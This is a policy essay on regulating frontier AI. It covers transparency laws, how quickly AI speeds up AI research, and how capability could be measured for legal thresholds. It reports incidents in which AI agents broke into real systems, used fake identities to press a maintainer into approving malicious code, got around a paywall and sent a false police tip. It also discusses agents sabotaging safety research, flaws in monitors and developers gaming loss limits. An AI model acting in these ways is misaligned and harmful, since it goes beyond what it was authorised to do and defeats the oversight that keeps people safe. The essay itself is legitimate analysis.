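The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, takes a position between setting new safety standards and passing no new law. Its report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law that requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans can last longer than one that names a particular safety test, because companies can update their plans. A named test may be out of date once every new model passes it.

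Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, because these measures help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. The measures would give a government much of the information and expertise it needs to operate a capability trigger.

Letting companies update their own plans is also the main weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could comply with the law by announcing that it does essentially nothing about a risk, or abandon a commitment by publishing a new policy. It expects that, without outside verification, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

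Audits like those in Illinois would help verify that companies keep their promises, but they wouldn't make anyone safer if the promises were weak. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns that a shortage of auditors could delay new models. Lorica worries about who pays the auditors, because before the financial crisis banks paid the credit rating agencies that rated their securities. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

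Supporters of transparency should watch what companies do when a model approaches one of their published capability thresholds. If companies strengthen their safeguards as promised, disclosure may be enough for now. If they weaken the threshold instead, without losing customers or investors, the law needs minimum standards.

*Radical Optionality* (2026) proposes more than disclosure. It would avoid overregulation in the short term while giving governments the information and legal authority to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Supporters of capability triggers also want governments to have these powers early, so the disagreement is fairly narrow. Waiting to decide when to act lets officials use what they have learned since the law passed, but it also gives a company with a valuable new model a better chance of talking them out of acting.

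## How far autonomous systems amplify AI's impact

Whether governments can safely wait depends on how quickly AI's effects could grow once companies let it act on its own. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that gains in capability and autonomy might soon "massively amplify" AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly enough for people to catch most mistakes. Much of their disagreement is about whether AI agents remove the delays that have so far kept people in charge.

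### Copies, speed and missing review

A chatbot's impact is limited by how much people can use its answers. An agent can act without waiting for people, and its operator can run many copies at once. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems can also act faster than people, absorb more knowledge and exchange information more quickly. In a hypothetical example, a company runs 10,000 agents around the clock, each working five times as fast as a person. Each agent would work 168 hours a week and do as much as 21 people working 40 hours each, so together the agents would do the work of 210,000 people.

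Adding more AI agents would speed up most projects only up to a point, because some steps have to wait for others. If agents can't split up or speed up a tenth of the work, they can finish the project at most ten times faster, however many of them work on the rest. They help most where the work divides easily, such as searching software for flaws or sending fraudulent emails.

Copies of a model also share its faults. If each of the 10,000 agents takes 500 actions a day and makes one mistake per 100,000 actions, the company has 50 mistakes a day to find among 5 million actions. If a reviewer can check 500 actions a day, checking everything would take 10,000 reviewers. In practice the company would check a sample, or have another AI system check the actions and pass doubtful cases to people.

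Competition can push companies to check agents' work even less. If an agent completes a task for $1 and a human check costs $9, a company that checks every task pays ten times as much as a rival that checks none. Bengio and colleagues feared that companies, governments and militaries would have to cut back on human verification or lose to others that did. People would then give AI systems influence without the systems having to plot for it.

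*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pressure inside AI companies. If agents did most of a developer's research, they could falsify safety experiments, insert bugs into code or plant harmful material in the data used to train their successors, and fewer people would be following the work closely enough to notice.

Companies have a reason to keep checking when mistakes are expensive. In the example above, if one task in 1,000 goes wrong and costs the company $10,000, skipping the checks adds an average of $10 in losses per task and saves only $9. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will be cautious with important decisions. Companies have less reason to check when somebody else pays for the damage, or when nobody traces it back to the agent.

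### What agents did on real systems

Several agents interfered with other people's systems in 2026, mostly during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews four cases. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

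Mythos 5 also created fake identities during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). During an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. In July, according to *Fortune*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it.

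The Philadelphia case best illustrates the lack of review, even though the tip was marked as spam. In the other cases, agents took harmful steps that nobody had approved. But the known damage was small, and an agent that pursues an assigned task recklessly is less alarming than one that gathers resources for its own goals. Better isolation of the test systems would also have prevented the four break-ins.

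Using AI to monitor AI can help with a shortage of human reviewers, but it has weaknesses too. In a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

### A simple model of AI doing AI research

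Copies and speed let a company do more of what AI can already do. When the work is AI research, they may also produce better models, which then do more research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the result depend on the returns to software research. Call these returns r, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Quality here means how much research the software can do on a fixed stock of chips. If S is the quality of the software and R is the total effort so far, both measured relative to their starting levels, then

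S = R^r.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that the effort added each month is proportional to software quality, S. Better software speeds up research, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. If r is above 1, the first effect is stronger and each doubling of quality takes less time than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

This version leaves out experiments, which need chips. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, objects that a faster team can write and debug code in hours instead of days but still needs cluster time, power and clean data to test its ideas. To include this, let b be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far research depends on labour. Multiplying the labour by k, with the same chips, then multiplies the research done by k^b. Each doubling of software quality takes

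2^(1/r − b)

times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates by itself only if r × b is greater than 1. The table shows how much difference this makes if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | b | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 times as long | 17 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | Equally long | 30 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 67 months |

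A company that keeps buying chips would progress faster than this, because more compute drives progress even when the feedback is too weak to do so. However, Eth and Davidson raise the possibility that progress will have to wait for new systems to finish training. If every improvement needed a three-month training run, any one line of models could improve at most four times a year, whatever the value of r.

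AI can help researchers a great deal without speeding up progress to the same extent. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI assistance speeds up research work but doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. To double the rate of progress, AI has to multiply research labour by four if b, the exponent on research labour, is 0.5, and by about ten if b is 0.3.

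### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

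Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks (those a program or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The published part of the case relies heavily on a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained points on its version of the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have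 understated its progress, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the trend. Scores from newer, unreleased internal models make a lasting change more likely. A government that watched only public releases would have missed this evidence.

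METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, so if the rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause. Epoch AI explains earlier acceleration across the industry by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It found that their scores on several measures rose two to three times as fast as other models' scores. METR's comparison period began before reasoning models were common, so the switch to them may account for some of the acceleration at Anthropic too.

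In an informal poll, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. If research labour really had grown 12-fold while progress only doubled, b would be about 0.28, and r would have to exceed 3.6 for progress to accelerate by itself. This estimate of b is probably too low, because some progress comes from larger training runs, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. METR treated the poll as very loose evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had earlier judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely, if that meant AI was as useful as making every technical employee work four times as fast.

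*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. This finding matters most for the feedback model, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

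METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. However, METR thought the public version of the company's report understated how much AI had accelerated research. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, while in the private version it wrote that AI plausibly had.

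### Anthropic's own figures

In June 2026 Anthropic published figures on its use of AI in *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, as Tom's Hardware reported. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold by April 2026.

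Nobody outside the company had audited these figures. Even if they are accurate, code is only one input to research, so an eightfold increase in code is compatible with METR's finding that progress roughly doubled. Faster training code is more directly valuable because it gets more out of the same chips, which eases the limit O'Shei describes. But a test that rewards a single measurable result is the kind of task AI does best.

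Alongside the measures of compute and AI-led research it introduced in September, Anthropic has a third that tracks how well people oversee agents on its systems. It plans to let embedded evaluators monitor all three. According to Mowshowitz, the forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on AI-led research and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

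The figures on AI-led research and on oversight are most useful together. AI could lead much more of the research without adding much danger if people could still see what it was doing and step in. But if AI's share of research rose while people's ability to intervene fell, governments would have reason to act even if the models had not yet shown dangerous capabilities in tests.

Clymer and colleagues instead count a company as having automated most of its research and engineering once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. This test is more relevant than counting lines of code, but a company would have to estimate the answer instead of looking it up.

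### How models do on ordinary research work

Models perform worse on work that is hard to grade automatically. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index.

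On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These are serious faults in an automated researcher, because a company that can test many more ideas needs good judgement about which to pursue and which results to believe. If people still have to supply that judgement, their time limits how much the agents can do.

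Epoch's results are consistent with METR's. A model that falls short of a good employee can still save that employee hours of work, and Epoch's tasks differ from training a frontier model. Together, the results suggest that AI speeds up human-directed research but cannot yet replace the researchers. That may not last long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

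### 2027 or 2040

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's assessment. Among them were Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They forecast that AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is the estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If AI has doubled the pace while people still direct the work, they can reasonably expect a larger effect once it needs less direction.

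On 27 November, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), published by Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted slower progress. Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long argued that AI research depends on experiments and compute as well as researchers' time, so adding more AI researchers brings diminishing gains, which corresponds to a low b in the model.

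Dates for replacing AI researchers are not directly comparable with dates for automating all work, because the first is a narrower achievement. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect advanced AI soon but worry little about it think it will take a long time to change the physical world. Cotra proposes asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries and robotics would make each year once AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work. Someone who answered "two" would see far less need for emergency powers than someone who answered "a hundred".

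METR's result should move forecasts earlier, but it doesn't yet show that acceleration will continue. Progress speeds up while AI is taking over a growing share of research, even if r × b is below 1, but the gain fades once little work remains to take over. One year of data from one company is not enough to distinguish this temporary speedup from the start of an explosion. Even Erdil's forecast supports preparing now, because a 20% chance before 2029 is far too high for a government to ignore.

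### What the speed means for triggers

A capability trigger is well suited to slow growth, because regulators have time to confirm a test result and developers have time to build safeguards before the next model arrives. Governments can also learn from early incidents like those of 2026, and most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour have time to work.

If AI research keeps accelerating, the same trigger will give less warning each year, and a buffer sized for today's pace may run out before the safeguards are ready. Clymer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that most of the safety practices they recommended would take more than two years to prepare. They therefore described their thresholds as aids to communication rather than triggers for action, and wanted the safeguards ready before AI reached those thresholds.

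A useful trigger for emergency powers, though hard to test, would be the point at which AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with limited compute and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, a stolen model could keep improving after the theft. Clymer and colleagues want developers to tell their home governments quickly about catastrophic risks in internal models, because when they wrote, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before public release.

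A sensible rule would therefore start disclosure and security duties when AI begins to do a large share of a company's research, well before anyone could demonstrate runaway growth. Stricter limits, such as waiting periods, could depend on how fast progress is speeding up, though the threshold would be hard to choose. According to Cotra, Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as AI raising progress to twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 includes values above and below that threshold.

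*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It argues that better access to company data would still help, because outsiders now depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures.

A company could narrow the disagreement by experimenting with its research teams, giving some more agents with the same number of chips and others more chips with the same number of agents. If the extra agents produced much better models, b would be high and Erdil's side should expect faster progress. If the teams with extra agents quickly ran out of compute for experiments, the AI Futures Project should move its forecast dates later. The experiment would have to include work that is hard to grade, or it would have the same weakness as the benchmarks.

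METR could also repeat its assessment in late 2027. If progress were still about twice the old rate despite AI doing much more of the research, the 2026 speedup would look like a one-time gain. If progress had reached four or five times the old rate without faster growth in compute, governments would have good reason to think the feedback was self-sustaining. They would need the unredacted data to tell which had happened, and in the second case they might have only months to respond.

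## Whether capability can be measured well enough to trigger a rule

Weapons tripwires, waiting periods for stronger models and emergency powers all require measuring what a model can do, accurately enough for the result to hold up in a dispute between a regulator and a company. Rules based on training compute avoid this problem only by using compute as a proxy for capability. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, noted in a call for research proposals that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and argued that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

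Regulators can choose from four main measures. Dangerous-capability tests check for a particular harmful skill, while time horizon, capability indexes and pretraining loss each express general ability as a single number.

### Testing for a harmful skill

The Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The result is

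uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

Suppose 15 of 50 people succeed with the model and 10 of another 50 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 27. So the model might give an attacker no help, or it might give far more than any sensible threshold would allow. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 points would take about 570 people in each group.

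Trials of practical size cannot measure very small risks. The earlier calculation, which started from an acceptable number of attacks, put the threshold at 0.01 percentage points. If nobody in a trial of n people succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would therefore take a trial of about 30,000 people in which everyone failed.

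A clear success is still strong evidence, because testers have watched people do something close to the dangerous act. The other three measures are less direct. But no developer can run a large trial on every version of every model, so most versions will get quicker, less informative tests.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, that take people between one second and about 30 hours. They timed skilled people on most of them, gave the tasks to 13 AI models and fitted a curve to each model's results:

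P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t.

A law that sets its threshold at 40-hour tasks also has to state a success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. On a logistic curve with that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The right rate depends on the danger. A hacker who can keep trying may need only a model that succeeds half the time, since five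 independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success.

The law also has to specify whose time it uses to measure a task's length. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 40 hours might take a maintainer 2 to 8 hours.

The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises roughly in proportion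 to the logarithm of human time, so the flat stretch matters more for interpreting past progress than for a threshold of 40 hours.

Precision is a bigger problem for a legal threshold. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model at the bottom of that range is almost a year away from a 40-hour threshold, while one at the top has already passed it. The interval is wide because METR had very few long tasks and had often estimated how long people would need for them instead of timing anyone.

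A model's estimated capability can also change when the test tasks change. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A company whose model crossed a legal threshold because the regulator had updated its tests would probably go to court.

### METR's attempt at harder tests

METR tried to extend the range of its tests in an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues concluded in the update that capability was getting harder to measure. They added tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still improving exponentially.

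Results on the open-ended tasks were different. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found the same gap between gradable work and judgement in its trials of ordinary research tasks. A single time horizon would hide this gap, so a legal threshold for automating AI research would need to be based on tests of both.

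Harder tests take a lot of human time. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts by people, which took 2,529 hours. Timing three people on each of 30 month-long tasks, at 167 working hours a month, would take about 15,000 hours. The new tasks might also soon become too easy. If horizons double every four months, tasks four times as long as the best model can manage now will be within reach of the best models in eight months. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* makes the same point about tests that models still fail, which developers need to argue that a capability is absent.

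Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests but said they needed much more work. For now, a regulator could use time horizons to judge how fast AI is improving, but would have trouble defending a strict threshold near the top of the scale.

### Combining many tests into one score

Ordinary benchmarks also stop being useful as models improve. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%.

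Ho and colleagues get around this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them at the same time. In their version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose, with invented values, that a is 0.2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 140. A model with a capability of 150 scores 88% and one with 160 scores 98%, so the benchmark barely separates them. On a benchmark of difficulty 155, the same models score 27% and 73%. Fitting all the results together puts models that took different tests on one scale, provided that enough of the tests and models overlap.

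Epoch AI's public index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It measures the most capable models more precisely than the time horizon does, but a threshold could still fall between two models that nobody can reliably tell apart. Epoch AI put GPT-5.1 at 150.3 (interval 148.8 to 152.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9 (interval 146.6 to 152.6). If the law used the central estimates, a duty that started at 150 would cover GPT-5.1 but not Claude Opus 4.5. If it used the upper ends of the intervals, the duty would cover both models and o3-pro, which had a central estimate of 148.8.

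The score also depends on which benchmarks go into it. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method for internal use, adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. The two sets of scores overlap too little to be directly comparable. A law would have to name one version and require someone outside the company to run it.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another. If so, a five-point gain at 130 may not equal a five-point gain at 180. This matters little for a rule with a fixed threshold, since a model is either above or below it. It is a serious problem for a rule triggered by the speed of progress, and for estimates such as METR's that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

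An index also averages over many skills, so a model that was unusually good at biology and mediocre at everything else could have an unremarkable score. An index therefore cannot replace tests for particular dangers.

### Pachocki's common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure of AI progress that does not rely on tasks. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. He concludes that the quality of those predictions is the best single guide to progress.

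For each token in a text it has not seen, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token in the text, the loss over N tokens is

L = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. If the probability is a quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

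Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, write that the figures cover 13 models, all tested on text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast.

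The measure has several advantages for regulators, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. It sums up broad ability in one number and does not saturate as benchmarks do. It may also warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can take the measurement before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant. That stage may carry risks of its own.

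The common limits Pachocki proposed would be "based on perplexity and other measurements". One milestone that would let developers pass a limit is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. The next models would reach that range in about two and a half to four months at the 2026 rate, compared with one and a half to two and a half years at the old rate.

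Du (2024) found that pretraining loss predicted performance on other tasks regardless of the size of the model or its training data. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level. But researchers found those levels in retrospect, by studying models that already existed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Governments can therefore expect something new when loss falls, but loss gives them little help in choosing safeguards.

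### Why companies' losses are not comparable

Davidmanheim (2026) objected the same day, in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, that companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, and shorter tokens are easier to predict on average, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower for the same quality of prediction.

Suppose one company's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, turns a passage into 100 tokens and another's turns it into 130. The first company's model has a loss of 1.0 per token and the second's has a loss of 0.77. Total loss on the passage is 100 × 1.0 = 100 for the first model and 130 × 0.77 ≈ 100 for the second, so the two predict it about equally well. But a rule that stopped development once loss fell below 0.8 per token would stop the second company while letting the first continue until its loss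 had fallen by another 0.2.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 have similar scores on Anthropic's capability index, 176.4 and 177.4, but their published losses are 0.761 and 0.243. Differences in test text and counting method, as well as in tokenizers, may contribute to the gap in loss.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the tokenizer problem. In the example, if the passage has 400 characters, both models have a loss of 0.25 per character. When the objection was raised, OpenAI staff replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal and that an adjustment would be easy. Davidmanheim thought a good-faith proposal should not leave other companies to explain why the rule needed adjusting to be fair.

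OpenAI's own trend may have a related flaw. Mowshowitz reports concern that the graph does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so that change alone could not explain an acceleration in 2026.

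Measuring every model's loss on the same text would solve most of these problems, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a reasonable third party could put such a text together fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The text would have to stay secret, because a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. It should also include more than computer code.

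### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He praised Pachocki for publishing the data and released Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but argued that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit because it does not reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The comparison below uses OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
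|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index differ by 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is much more capable. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the same index scores. Epoch AI's public scores, which come from a different mix of benchmarks, put the four models in the same order, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's private tests.

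Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, while their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. The gap has not closed in 2026. An unreleased model from August has a loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8, and Fable 5.2 has 0.237 and 179.4. According to 机器之心, METR also found that the index had not accelerated as sharply as the fall in OpenAI's loss.

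This rules out a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had not quite proposed that, since the original wording included "other measurements". Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki listed progress outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mainly about how much weight to give to loss.

### How a limit on loss could go wrong

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse, for example by changing how training winds down or by training the model partly on something other than predicting the next token. Reinforcement learning could then bring the finished model to full capability. Making a capability index look worse is harder, because the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results. This contrast is less convincing for a model that the company keeps to itself, because no customer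 would see the score and the company could report results from a weak set-up while its researchers used a strong one.

Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would need access to the training code and data to find subtler ones. They might also have to train the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden.

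The third objection is that if a limit stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier because one badly designed reward among thousands of training environments can teach a model to misbehave. Anthropic put four models through the same later training and scored them for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Each stronger pretrained model scored lower, with Haiku 5.5 at 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

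Kaplan accepts that four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test, which may be why it behaved well. There is also a risk to monitoring, because OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Neither company has shown which risk is greater.

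Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit on loss would be good, but not as good as the caps on research compute and delays before internal use that they proposed elsewhere. They worry that existing pretrained models may already be strong enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Companies would also keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a six-month limit would leave a company with unused improvements equivalent to having about 2.4 times as much compute. The company could apply them as soon as the limit ended, or a rival could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit because most ways of slowing AI let some unused progress accumulate, and an agreed standard can be amended.

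### Using several measures together

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding three measures: the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how far AI is speeding up AI research, including how much people remain involved. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models, and a waiting period after training would give them time.

A rule that uses four measures has to specify how many of them must cross their thresholds. Suppose each measure catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and gives a false alarm on a harmless model 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any single measure can trigger the rule, it catches 99.8% of dangerous models but also covers 19% of harmless ones. If all four must cross their thresholds, false alarms almost disappear, but the rule catches only 41% of dangerous models. Real errors would overlap, so the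 difference between the two versions would be smaller. It still makes sense to let any one measure trigger a light duty, such as further testing, and to require more measures to cross their thresholds before imposing a heavier one.

### Weak testing and models that recognise tests

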